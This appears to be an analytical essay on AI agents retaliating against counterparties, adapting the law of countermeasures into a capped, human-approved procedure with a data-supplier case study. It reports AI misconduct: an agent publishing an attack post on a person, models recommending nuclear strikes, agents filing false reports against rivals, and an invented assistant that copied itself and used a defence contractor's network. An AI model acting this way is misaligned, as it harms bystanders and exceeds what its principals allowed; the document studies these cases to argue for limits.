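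A model's answer often changes by chance, even when its role and the wording stay the same. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that language also made a difference, with some models recommending a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

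The studies therefore support narrow claims about a model's behavior rather than general descriptions of it as vengeful or forgiving. For example, GPT-5.2 held back in Payne's open-ended crises but not under a deadline. The Rathbun case supports the same conclusion, because its operator switched between models from several companies, which made the instruction file a more constant influence on the agent than any one model.

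The behaviour can do harm even if it is role-play, since Shambaugh had to deal with a real post about him either way. The distinction still affects where an operator should look for the danger, because a model's good record under one prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave with a combative character, a deadline and permission to publish. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system in the configuration people will use. Because the answers vary by chance, an operator would also have to run each test many times and look at the worst responses as well as the average.

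## A retaliation procedure for AI agents built from the legal rules

A model that holds back under one prompt may attack under another, so an operator should not leave the limits on retaliation to the model. Ordinary software between the model and the outside world can check each proposed response and block any that breaks a rule. Most of the legal conditions can be written as such checks. The prior demand, the cap on the response, the preference for reversible measures and the duty to stop come from the law of countermeasures. Last resort, approval at the highest level and the protection of bystanders come mainly from the law of reprisals in war.

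### The steps in order

In this version, P is the party that seems to have done wrong.

```
WHEN P seems to have wronged the principal:

1. VERIFY    Check that P owed the principal a duty, that someone
             broke it, and that P is responsible.
             If any of these is unproven, log the case and stop.
2. DEMAND    Tell P what went wrong, what would cure it, and by when.
             If P cures or disproves the wrong in time, log and stop.
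3. REMEDY    Try what could settle the matter without harming P:
             a joint check, a late delivery, mediation, a complaint.
             If one of these works, log and stop.
4. APPROVE   Ask the principal whether to respond, up to what cap,
             and until what date. If no approval comes, stop.
5. CHOOSE    Among responses that the contract and the law allow,
             take the mildest useful one that fits under the cap
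             and that the agent can undo.
6. SPARE     If it would cut off or expose anyone other than P,
             go back to step 5. If nothing is left, stop.
7. ANNOUNCE  Log the evidence and the response. Tell P what the
             response is and what will end it. Then act.
8. RESTORE   When P cures the wrong, undo the response. On the end
             date, undo it or ask the principal again.

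WHEN another party takes a measure against the principal:

9. ACCEPT    If it answers a real wrong by the principal and keeps
             to limits like these, cure the wrong and do not retaliate.
             Otherwise go to step 1, with the measure as the wrong.
```

Step 5 is stricter than the law of countermeasures, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation. The agent may respond only in ways its principal was already entitled to, such as withholding a payment under a clause that allows it. If a supplier broke one contract, a court would generally not excuse the company for breaking another in response.

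| Step | What the agent needs | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The contract, delivery records, proof of who sent what | The agent's own software loses data and counts the loss as a breach; an impostor uses P's credentials |
| Demand | A channel to P's agent and to a person; a realistic deadline | Nobody reads the message; P needs longer to repair the fault; P uses the time to move its money |
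| Remedy | A list of procedures, with a time limit for each | P drags out the talks; the complaints office never answers |
| Approve | A named person and a short, accurate summary | The person approves everything unread, or is asleep |
| Choose | An estimate of the loss, the cap, a tested way to undo each response | The agent overestimates the loss; the response turns out to be permanent |
| Spare | A list of who depends on the service the response would affect | Other companies rely on it without the agent's knowledge |
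| Announce | A log that nobody can quietly edit | P cannot connect the response with the wrong; a public accusation does more harm than the response |
| Restore | A definition of cure, written in advance, and a timer | The agent keeps finding new faults; the program that started the response crashes before ending it |
| Accept | A record of the principal's own breaches | The agent does not know about its side's breach and takes a fair response for an attack |

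Approval is the step most likely to become a formality. An agent that handles hundreds of disputes a day can send its supervisor an overwhelming number of requests, and people who review many similar requests stop reading them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards as part of a wider scheme that ties each agent to a registered person or company. The agent cannot suppress or bypass a request for approval, and once a person approves, the software carries out only the act described in the request. If there are too many requests, the scheme narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. It records every approval against a named person, so somebody is accountable for a careless one. Blycha and colleagues concede that the system does not control the quality of that person's judgment.

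The number of requests would also fall if the responsible person decided common cases in advance, in terms that the software enforces. For example, a company could approve all payment holds under $50 in advance and review larger ones individually.

### A supplier that delivers 70 records out of 100

Suppose a property website buys 100 records of newly advertised homes every weekday from a data supplier, at $2 a record. Software agents run the contract on both sides. One week the supplier's agent delivers only 70 records a day, so by Friday evening 150 records, worth $300, are missing.

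The website's agent first counts the records in the supplier's signed delivery files. It uses these files rather than its own database because a fault in the website's import software could have dropped records after they arrived. Each file contains 70 records instead of the 100 the contract requires, and the signatures show that the files came from the supplier.

The agent also looks at which records are missing. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, suggests that random errors point to a malfunction and systematically biased ones to intent. If the missing homes are a random mix, the supplier's software has probably failed. If they are always the homes that cost most to research, the supplier may be saving money. The supplier owes the records either way, but the agent has reason to allow more time for repair if the cause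 is a fault.

At 18:30 on Friday the agent sends this demand to the supplier's agent, with a copy to the supplier's operations manager:

> Your files for Monday to Friday contain 350 records. The contract requires 500. Please deliver the missing 150, or show that you delivered them, by 18:00 on Tuesday. Otherwise we will hold back $300, the price of the missing records, from Wednesday's payment of $1,000. We will release the money as the records arrive. You can reach a person at our company by replying to this message.

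Full deliveries resume on Monday, but the 150 records do not arrive. The website's agent proposes comparing the two companies' logs and offers to take the missing records in instalments. The comparison confirms the count, which the supplier's agent accepts, but it ignores the offer. On Tuesday evening the website's data manager approves a response of up to $300, for no more than 30 days. The website's agent then compares five possible responses.

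| Possible response | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Hold back the price of the missing records | Chosen: it costs $300, the contract allows it, and a payment undoes it |
| Hold back the whole weekly payment | Rejected: $1,000 is over the cap |
| Stop sending the supplier corrections of wrong addresses | Rejected: the supplier's other customers rely on the corrected data |
| Post a warning about the supplier on a marketplace | Rejected: the agent cannot measure the damage or take it back |
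| Remove all the supplier's homes from the website | Rejected: it would hurt people looking for homes and people selling them |

The website's users should not suffer from the dispute either. The site keeps every record it has received and tells visitors that last week's listings are incomplete. It buys stopgap data from a second supplier for people who signed up for alerts. The website may be able to claim that cost as damages later, but the agent does not add it to the $300.

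On Thursday the supplier delivers 120 of the missing records, and the agent releases $240 within the hour. The last 30 arrive on Friday. The agent pays the remaining $60, tells the supplier that the matter is closed and logs the date. If the records had never come, the hold would have lasted 30 days, and the data manager would then have decided whether to renew it, deduct the money permanently or sue.

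The supplier's agent should not slow its deliveries in response to the hold, because the website announced the hold in advance and limited it to the price of the missing goods. If the website had held back the full $1,000, the supplier could have treated the extra $700 as a wrong and sent its own demand.

### What the demand is worth

The demand delays the response by two working days, so it needs a justification. Suppose the supplier falls short on 1 day in 50, and the website's agent catches every shortfall but also raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 of the other days, for example because the import software failed. Over 10,000 days, the agent raises 200 true alarms and 98 false ones. If it responds to each alarm at once, about a third of its responses will be against a supplier that did nothing wrong.

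Now suppose the agent sends a demand first, and in nine out of ten false alarms the supplier can show that it delivered the records. If every real breach persists, 200 true alarms and about 10 false ones remain, so about 5 per cent of the responses are mistaken.

| Case, over 10,000 days | Responses to real breaches | Mistaken responses | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach on 1 day in 50, no demand | 200 | 98 | 33% |
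| Same, with a demand | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Same, and the demand alone cures half the real breaches | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Breach on 1 day in 500, no demand | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| Same, with a demand | 20 | 10 | 33% |

The third row has a higher share of mistakes than the second but is the better outcome, because the agent makes the same number of mistakes and 100 breaches end without retaliation. An operator should therefore watch the number of mistaken responses as well as their share. The last two rows show that retaliation is most likely to be mistaken against the most reliable partners. If a supplier almost never fails, the agent should doubt its alarm, and a second independent check is worthwhile.

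If the supplier keeps delivering 70 records a day, waiting two more working days costs the website $120 in missing records. This estimate favors the fast response, because it assumes that responding fast would have ended the shortfall immediately and that the website never recovers the $120. The demand then costs $24,000 over the 200 real breaches and prevents 88 mistaken responses, so it is worthwhile if a mistaken response costs more than about $270. One that drives away an honest supplier will probably cost far more.

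The calculation depends heavily on the supplier's ability to prove its innocence. Signed files make that easy, but if both sides read the same faulty log, the demand won't clear an innocent supplier. A dishonest supplier will also deny real breaches, and if the agent believes one in five of those denials, 40 of the 200 real breaches go unanswered.

Experiments support checking before punishing, for both people and agents. In *The cost of noise* (2021), people in a group game could pay to punish one another. When the researchers added strong random noise to the punishments, average earnings fell from 10.1 units a round to 5.6, and the chance that a player punished someone rose from 35 to 53 per cent.

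Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and fishing from a shared lake. Half the agents in each were bad actors. Some were models trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, and others were models prompted to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained bad actors filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so. A platform that removed everyone they reported removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. When a very small language model checked each report first, the platform got better at telling good agents from bad in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor. A complaint to a marketplace, which looks like a harmless remedy in step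 3 of the procedure, can therefore be used to attack competitors unless the marketplace checks it.

### Caps on each response and on the total

A $300 cap on each response does not limit the total cost of a dispute. Suppose the supplier disputes the count and answers the hold by withholding $300 worth of data, and the website retaliates in turn. At one $300 response a day, the dispute would cost the two companies $9,000 over 30 days. If neither agent may impose more than $450 on the other in one dispute, the total cannot exceed $900. Unlike the bar on counter-reprisals, a total cap works even when the sides disagree about who began.

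It is safer to count all the agent's retaliation against one counterparty within a period, such as a quarter, than to count it by dispute, since an agent could treat every answer as a new dispute. The limit should also apply to the company as a whole, or a firm with 40 purchasing agents would have 40 allowances.

A persistent wrongdoer can use up a total cap. If the website may impose $1,000 a quarter and the supplier falls $300 short every week, the website reaches the cap in the fourth week and cannot respond to the shortfalls in the remaining nine. When the agent reaches the total, it should therefore stop its automatic responses and refer the case to a person, who can complain, sue or end the contract. A cap per response is still useful because it prevents the agent from using the whole $1,000 on one bad day.

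Operators would do better to publish the cap and keep secret which records the website will spot-check. If the published cap is $300, a supplier that has lost $300 can see that nothing worse is coming, and an auditor can check whether the agent kept to the limit. A secret cap adds deterrence only against suppliers that fear the worst, and those suppliers may strike first. For a supplier that goes by averages, a cap equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $600 deters no better than a known cap of $300. The supplier's agent may also discover a secret cap by committing small breaches and seeing how much it loses each time.

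### When the opponent budgets for the penalty

An opponent that knows the cap on retaliation may break the rules anyway if it expects to gain more than it loses. *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework for governing groups of agents, raises this problem with schemes whose only penalty is suspension, because aggressive agents may accept an occasional suspension and carry on. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) starts from the principle that a sanction must outweigh the gain from the wrong. A response limited to the victim's loss cannot guarantee this, because the wrongdoer may gain more than the victim loses.

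The supplier's case is worse than this, because restoring full payment once the supplier cures the breach can let it cheat without losing anything. Suppose each record costs the supplier $1.20 to produce, so leaving out 150 saves it $180. If the website notices, the supplier delivers the missing records late and still receives its full payment. If the website does not notice, the supplier keeps the $180. Even with a 90 per cent chance of discovery, it gains $18 a week on average.

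A charge for lateness would close this gap, provided the website keeps it after the records arrive. The charge fits the legal model, which also requires compensation. To deter the supplier, it must exceed $180 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the chance of discovery. That threshold is $20 when *p* is 90 per cent, $60 at 75 per cent and $180 at 50 per cent, so better checks allow a smaller charge. Counting records is easy, so *p* should be close to 1 for a plain shortfall. *p* would be much lower if the supplier padded its files with invented homes.

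Contract law limits these charges, since courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that punishes instead of compensating. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models the highest penalty that courts would enforce in AI contracts. In the model, this ceiling settles at compensation in the United States and Austria. In England, where courts ask whether the sum protects a legitimate interest, more than one ceiling can be stable, so the parties cannot be sure what a court will allow. Courts in either system would probably enforce a $20 charge on a $300 shortfall, but they might not enforce a $180 charge.

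The website can also raise the charge for each repetition, so that a supplier cannot plan on paying the initial charge every week. This burdens an honest supplier with a recurring fault. Johnson's rules offer some relief by putting a malfunctioning agent in quarantine, where its work counts for less but no violation goes on its record. The ordinary sanctions apply once the quarantine's time limit passes, so an operator cannot avoid them indefinitely by claiming that its agent is broken.

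The best reply to the objection that a supplier can budget for the agent's retaliation is that the cap limits only what the agent does by itself. The website spends $52,000 a year with this supplier and may decline to renew the contract. A supplier that budgets for a $300 hold must also budget for losing the customer, unless it knows the website has nowhere else to go.

For the same reason, the agent should restore dealings more readily with some partners than with others. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a strategy that punished a defection once and then tried to cooperate again could be exploited when cooperation was worth little, and it failed when exploiters dominated the population. Quick and full restoration suits a $52,000 relationship better than a single purchase from an unknown seller, who should perhaps deliver before the agent pays.

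### Proposals for sanctions among agents

The procedure so far covers two parties, but several recent proposals would have a platform or a whole community of agents impose the sanctions. They disagree about whether sanctions change an agent's behaviour at all. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that liability, asset seizure and reputational damage will change it, provided that they affect the agent's goals and the agent learns of them. Johnson is less confident, because many agents keep no memory between interactions and may not know about a sanction they received an hour earlier. Johnson therefore wants the platform to enforce sanctions by limiting access, let agents and operators look up their status, and notify operators when sanctions become serious. This design is safer because it limits the damage even if the agent never learns, and it gives the operator a reason to repair the agent.

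Most of the proposals use a ladder of penalties. Johnson's runs from a warning through rate limits and suspension to a ban, and weights offences by severity. One version in *Institutional AI* moves an agent from active to warned, fined and suspended, with fines taken as lower earnings or money held in escrow. The paper also describes restoring an agent to full standing after a set period of good conduct, and warns that complicated ladders are hard to calibrate and hard for simple agents to predict. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* lists penalties that suit software, such as disabling an agent's communication channels or revoking its access to shared memory or particular tools. All of these are easy to reverse, which fits step 5. Johnson's simulation tested the knowledge base's voting rules but not the sanctions, so it provides no evidence that the ladder works.

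Ye and Steinhardt did test penalties for agents that make false accusations. One mechanism removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, much as the law of countermeasures turns a mistaken accuser into a wrongdoer. It worked very well against agents with explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. But it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes, and in one setting it performed worse than chance. Their most consistent mechanism, which came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, left false accusers in place and gave their reports less weight. It scored each agent's reliability as

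(2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is the number of its valid reports, *f* the number of false ones and *k* a penalty factor. With *k* = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.33 after one false report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three. Because each false report costs more than the last, an agent cannot keep a steady score by mixing true accusations with false ones.

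An agent that sends thousands of demands will make some mistakes, so this result suggests that it should pay for each error and lose standing only for repeated ones. However, the simulations were artificial: they ran for 15 rounds, divided the agents into good and bad, and made removal the only penalty. They therefore cannot show how well agents behave after a platform restores them.

Blycha and colleagues come closest to describing the whole procedure. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, each agent carries contracts that software can read, and a checking program allows an act, denies it or refers it elsewhere before it happens. Contracts between companies would set notice and remedy periods, fallbacks for when an agent fails, and a way to resolve disputes. They also recognise that a response can itself be wrongful. Software that restricts a partner without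 cause may put its own principal in breach, so the two parties agree in advance how far the software may go.

One candidate sanction in the paper is based on the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, hunters in the Ituri forest of central Africa who had no chiefs or courts. A hunter named Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's so that the game ran into it first. The others took his meat, laughed at him and refused to speak to him for several hours. Later that night he joined the singing and was accepted back into the group. In the version for agents, any agent that saw a breach would report it. Once the system had verified the report, each counterparty would restrict its dealings with the offender in proportion to the breach, and lift the restriction once the breach was remedied.

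The cap on the total matters even more here than between two companies. If 40 customers each cut their orders by $300 because the supplier had failed one of them by $300, each cut would be proportionate, but the supplier would lose $12,000 in orders. Cephu's band could see how much he had already suffered and stop together. To do the same, companies would need a shared count of the sanctions already in force.

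Blycha and colleagues have begun simulations on a supercomputer but have not published results. They also have a commercial interest in the design, since they invite governments and companies to discuss building it. Their paper names algorithms for grace, remedy and reinstatement but leaves the details to a later paper. Those algorithms would have to determine how long a wrongdoer has to respond, what counts as a cure and when normal dealings resume.

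## Whether states are a good model for AI agents

States seldom have a court that can compel a wrongdoer to appear, but most AI agents act for people and companies that do. Those people and companies also have contracts, and often a marketplace that can freeze either side's account. Under certain conditions, international law excuses a state that breaks a rule in response to a wrong, but it does not excuse a company or its software. An operator could make its agent follow the same conditions, but this would not give the operator the legal permission that a state has.

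### Courts and platforms

When the supplier's agent delivers 70 records instead of 100, the supplier has broken the contract and the website can sue. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. A marketplace that hosts both companies can act faster than a tribunal, because it can hold a payment or suspend an account within hours. No international body has comparable control over two states.

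This help is sometimes unavailable. A lawsuit over $300 would usually cost more than $300, and the supplier may be abroad or impossible to identify. Larger cases are slow. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit came four months after the July attack, and a judgment may take years.

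When courts are ineffective, a state can regain the right to self-help, but a private party does not gain that right. Under the ILC Articles, A may close its airports again if B obstructs the arbitration. The owner of a stolen bicycle still may not take the neighbour's lawnmower, even if the police do nothing and a court case would cost more than the bicycle.

### Companies that strike back

A company under attack may defend its own network, for example by blocking traffic or luring the intruder into an isolated decoy system. If it enters the attacker's network without permission, it is "hacking back". Google did so to stop an attack on its intellectual property and email accounts, which the press reported in January 2010. In 2011 Facebook disabled the main control server of a gang that had spread malicious software through its site. Couzigou's *Hacking-Back by Non-State Actors and the Rule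 of Law* describes both cases and attributes such responses to weak public enforcement. Police forces often lack the skills, foreign governments may not cooperate, and investigators never identify most attackers.

The usual argument for self-help by states does not extend to companies under international law. States and international organisations may take countermeasures, but according to *Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016), private parties may not. A company harmed by a foreign state must turn to a government that has the right to respond. The government may authorise the company to carry out the countermeasure, but the company then acts on the government's behalf.

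If attackers are private criminals, a government cannot take countermeasures against them, because only states commit the kind of wrong that justifies countermeasures. It may act against the state the attackers operate from if that state knowingly let the attack continue. Its response must be proportionate to that state's failure to stop the attack, which may be a much smaller wrong than the attack itself.

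International law generally does not prohibit private hacking back, but national criminal law does. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which had 64 parties in September 2019, requires them to criminalise unauthorised access to computer systems. Its explanatory report allows for defences such as self-defence, but Couzigou found no party that read it as permission to hack back. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2017 would have let victims of persistent intrusions enter an attacker's system to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. In 2013, Singapore created certificates that let chosen organisations act against national security threats without risking prosecution, but it later repealed the scheme.

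Couzigou opposes a general private right to hack back because citizens accept the state's rule in exchange for its protection. A critic could reply that the bargain fails when the state provides no protection. Her proposal to let a few licensed operators hack back under government supervision survives this objection, and those operators could be identified and lose their licences. The greater danger of unlicensed hacking back is hitting the wrong computers. Attackers often work through botnets, networks of machines they have taken over, so a company that damages the machines attacking it may be damaging those of other victims.

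An AI agent can easily make the same mistake on its operator's behalf. Suppose the 150 missing records are on the supplier's server, and the website's agent still has a password from an earlier project. It could download exactly what the supplier owes. In her Chatham House paper, Dias writes that a state may arguably take direct action of this kind as a countermeasure. But even if the website's agent proved the breach, sent a demand, took no more than the supplier owed and harmed no bystander, it would probably still be committing unauthorised access.

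### What lawful responses leave

The retaliation procedure already limits the website's agent to lawful responses, such as holding back the price of the missing records. The website can also buy less, claim damages or end the contract after a serious breach. The International Law Commission similarly distinguished countermeasures from suspending or ending a treaty after a material breach. A state that takes a countermeasure needs an excuse because it breaks an obligation that still binds it, while a state that lawfully ends the treaty no longer has that obligation. The website likewise needs no excuse for holding back $300, because the payment clause allows it.

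A victim that keeps to lawful responses has less leverage. After the boats are seized, A can choose which of its obligations to B to suspend. The website has only its contract and its future orders, so it must arrange its leverage before anything goes wrong. If it pays $1,000 in advance for a week's records and receives none, it has no money to hold back. If it pays at the end of the week, the supplier risks delivering the records without being paid. Paying $200 a day limits either side's possible loss to one day's records or payment. A buyer who will never deal with the seller again has no future orders to withdraw and may need escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

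States that take countermeasures must send a demand and keep the measures proportionate, because countermeasures break a rule. Retorsion is lawful, so it requires neither. Likewise, unless the contract says otherwise, the website may decline to renew it over one missing record, or even if no records are missing. An agent can therefore do serious harm without breaking a rule, for instance if a dominant marketplace uses it to drop small sellers. An operator that wants its agent to send a demand, cap its response and set an end date must adopt these limits voluntarily or write them into its contracts.

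The law sets some limits on retaliation by companies' AI agents. For example, competition law may forbid customers from agreeing to cut off a supplier, so any scheme in which many companies' agents sanction the same offender could be illegal.

### Advantages of software over governments

A and B had no common record of where the boats were, but the website and the supplier can sign every delivery and each keep a copy, so they can agree within seconds that 150 records are missing. They may still disagree about what the supplier owed, for example if the contract promises "newly advertised homes" and the supplier left out homes that sellers had withdrawn and advertised again.

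Software could make a promise easier to trust than a state can. Lieblich's hardest condition for a successful reprisal was that the enemy believe the pressure would stop once it complied. An escrow service can run a program that pays the supplier as soon as a signed delivery arrives, even if the website no longer wants to pay, so the supplier has to trust the service and its code but not the website. A's promise to reopen its airports, by contrast, would always depend on what A's ministers decided later. But the program can release money only on conditions it can check. It can count records, but it would struggle to judge whether they are accurate.

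Software may also lack the anger that makes people retaliate too hard. A fixed program that holds back $300 whenever 150 records are missing does lack it, but this is less certain for language models, which learn from human writing. The post attacking Shambaugh read like something an angry person might write, whatever produced it. An operator therefore gets this advantage mainly from the fixed checks around the model.

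An agent can reverse a response in seconds, while a government may need weeks to restore flights. Dias notes that suspending aviation obligations can cause irreparable loss of revenue or reputation, which is why states need only choose reversible measures "as far as possible". An agent's response can also have lasting effects. If the website blocks a payment on Friday and the supplier cannot pay its staff that day, releasing the money on Monday does not undo the missed payday.

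### Speed, copies and uncertain identity

The speed that lets agents undo a response also lets them escalate. Suppose two agents each respond within a second and return 10 per cent more than they received. If the exchange starts with a $300 hold, the sixtieth response comes within a minute and is about $91,000. A cap or a human approval would stop this exchange, but most of the speed would be lost. Without such limits, people may be unable to step in. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at such speed and scale.

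Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies buy from one supplier, and each company's agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing it on any day. If the errors are independent, about ten agents accuse the supplier wrongly on an average day. If all the companies run the same software and the errors come from a shared fault, all 1,000 agents accuse it on one day in 100, on average, and none do on the other days. The average is still ten a day. But the supplier can answer ten mistaken demands, and it may not survive a day on which every customer withholds payment. Governments use different intelligence services and lawyers, so they are less likely to all misread the same event.

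There are also fewer than 200 states, and a state cannot abandon its territory and return under another name. AI agents can disappear, and their operators can start new ones almost for free. In an invented case from *How to Count AIs*, a family's AI assistant offers to speed up their internet connection. It launches 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents find that the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

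According to Blycha and colleagues, the existing protocols that agents use to communicate can show that an agent exists and is technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Cyber investigators face a similar problem when they trace an attack to a server but cannot tell which state was responsible. An agent following the retaliation procedure would have to stop at the first step because it could not identify the responsible party.

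Manipulated evidence makes the gap more dangerous. A signature on a delivery file shows whose key signed it, but not who was using the key. In the imaginary cyberattack that led a state to black out the wrong country, an intelligence service planted the clues. One person with a stolen password might be able to send short files in the supplier's name and provoke its customers into retaliating. Some governments worry about acting too late. Finland has said that a state may be able to attribute a hostile cyber operation only afterwards, although states normally take countermeasures while the wrong is still under way. Dias replies that attribution must still come first. Waiting for attribution would do a website little harm when the loss is a few hundred records.

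Even a response against the right party may not influence the AI system that caused the wrong. *How to Count AIs* explains why with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can accept every punishment and hand her money to Betty. Similarly, a dishonest operator could let a marketplace ban one agent and carry on with a copy.

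The paper's evidence that penalties can still change an agent's behaviour is that agents already switch methods when a tool is slow or expensive. This is reasonable evidence that they respond to delay and expense during a task, but weaker evidence that a fine today will change what a new copy does tomorrow. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It would hold its own money, and its acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. The hope is that competition would eliminate badly organised companies until each survivor pursued one consistent set of goals, so that penalties could influence its behaviour. Nobody has yet seen this happen. The simpler half of the proposal, a named owner behind every act, would help victims even if it never does, because they would know whom to sue.

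### Two readings of the legal record

States have kept retaliation within limits, and over the past century they have also banned many forms of it. A designer of AI agents could take this record as a reason to set good limits on retaliation or as a reason to rule it out.

States have never abolished countermeasures. Dias found that most of the developing countries that opposed them as a tool of powerful states objected on policy grounds, and only a few, such as Brazil and Uruguay, denied that the right existed. The Commission limited countermeasures instead of banning them. Interest in them has since grown. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*, observe that countermeasures became central to states' legal debates only with cyber operations, because they seemed to give victims a legal basis for hacking back.

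The best argument for limiting retaliation rather than banning it is that a ban often changes only what the retaliation is called. Governments at war, for example, have described their retaliatory strikes as attacks on military targets. An operator that forbids its agents to retaliate will probably still run software that withholds payments, lowers trust scores and closes accounts, and call this risk management. A cap and an end date restrain these acts whatever the operator calls them.

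The advice that AI agents should give up retaliation is based on how international law has changed. Since the blockade of Venezuela in 1902, states have outlawed armed reprisals and most reprisals against civilians, and WTO members have agreed to ask permission before they retaliate. The ILC Articles give way where states have agreed on a special procedure, and the Commission mentioned the WTO's as an example. On this view, as the interwar lawyers assumed, the case for self-help weakens as enforcement improves. The best argument for the advice is that the people and companies behind AI agents already have courts and complaints offices, so a designer who gave agents something like countermeasures would be bringing back a form of self-help that national law mostly denies to private people.

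States' right to retaliate narrowed less steadily than this account suggests. States banned reprisals against enemy civilians in 1977, when there was no international court to try war crimes instead, and the WTO's appeal court no longer hears appeals. Before relying on a marketplace's complaints office, an operator would need to know that it answers complaints and decides most of them correctly.

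For private agents, the two kinds of advice overlap a good deal. Both rule out breaking into the supplier's server, and neither can oblige the website to renew its contract. Both would also allow the $300 hold, since the website is only declining to pay for records it never received. They differ when the agent wants to cancel $600 of next week's orders. The contract may well permit this, but the cancellation is meant to pressure the supplier into acting faster, and the loss is larger than the sum in dispute. Someone who wants to limit retaliation would ask whether the agent had sent a demand and whether $600 was proportionate, while someone who wants to give it up would have the agent complain to the marketplace and let a person decide about future orders.

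### Settings that favour each reading

| Setting | Advice that fits better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term partners with signed records and small claims | Write limits | A lawsuit costs more than the claim, and both sides have future business to protect |
| Known companies in countries without a usable court | Write limits and use escrow | Nobody else will respond, but the parties can arrange their leverage in advance |
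| A marketplace that checks complaints quickly and accurately | Give retaliation up | The marketplace can hear both sides and count the sanctions already in force |
| Open networks with unknown counterparties | Give retaliation up | Identities are cheap to replace and evidence is easy to forge |
| One agent's copies working for many customers | Give up automatic pressure | A single fault could turn every copy against the same company |

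In any of these settings, an agent may still refuse a deal or stop paying for goods that do not arrive; the advice concerns pressure beyond that. An operator can also change its setting, for example by paying through escrow, which may reduce its need to put pressure on a partner.

The law of countermeasures applies directly to an AI agent that a government uses. If B's military cyber command runs the agent, the agent's acts are B's acts. Couzigou notes that automatic defences are more effective because identifying an attack and choosing a response take time. B may use such defences freely inside its own network. An automatic counterattack on A's computers is harder to justify, because B must first establish that A is responsible and, on the stricter view, call on A to stop. Dias would also require extra precaution in measuring a cyber response.
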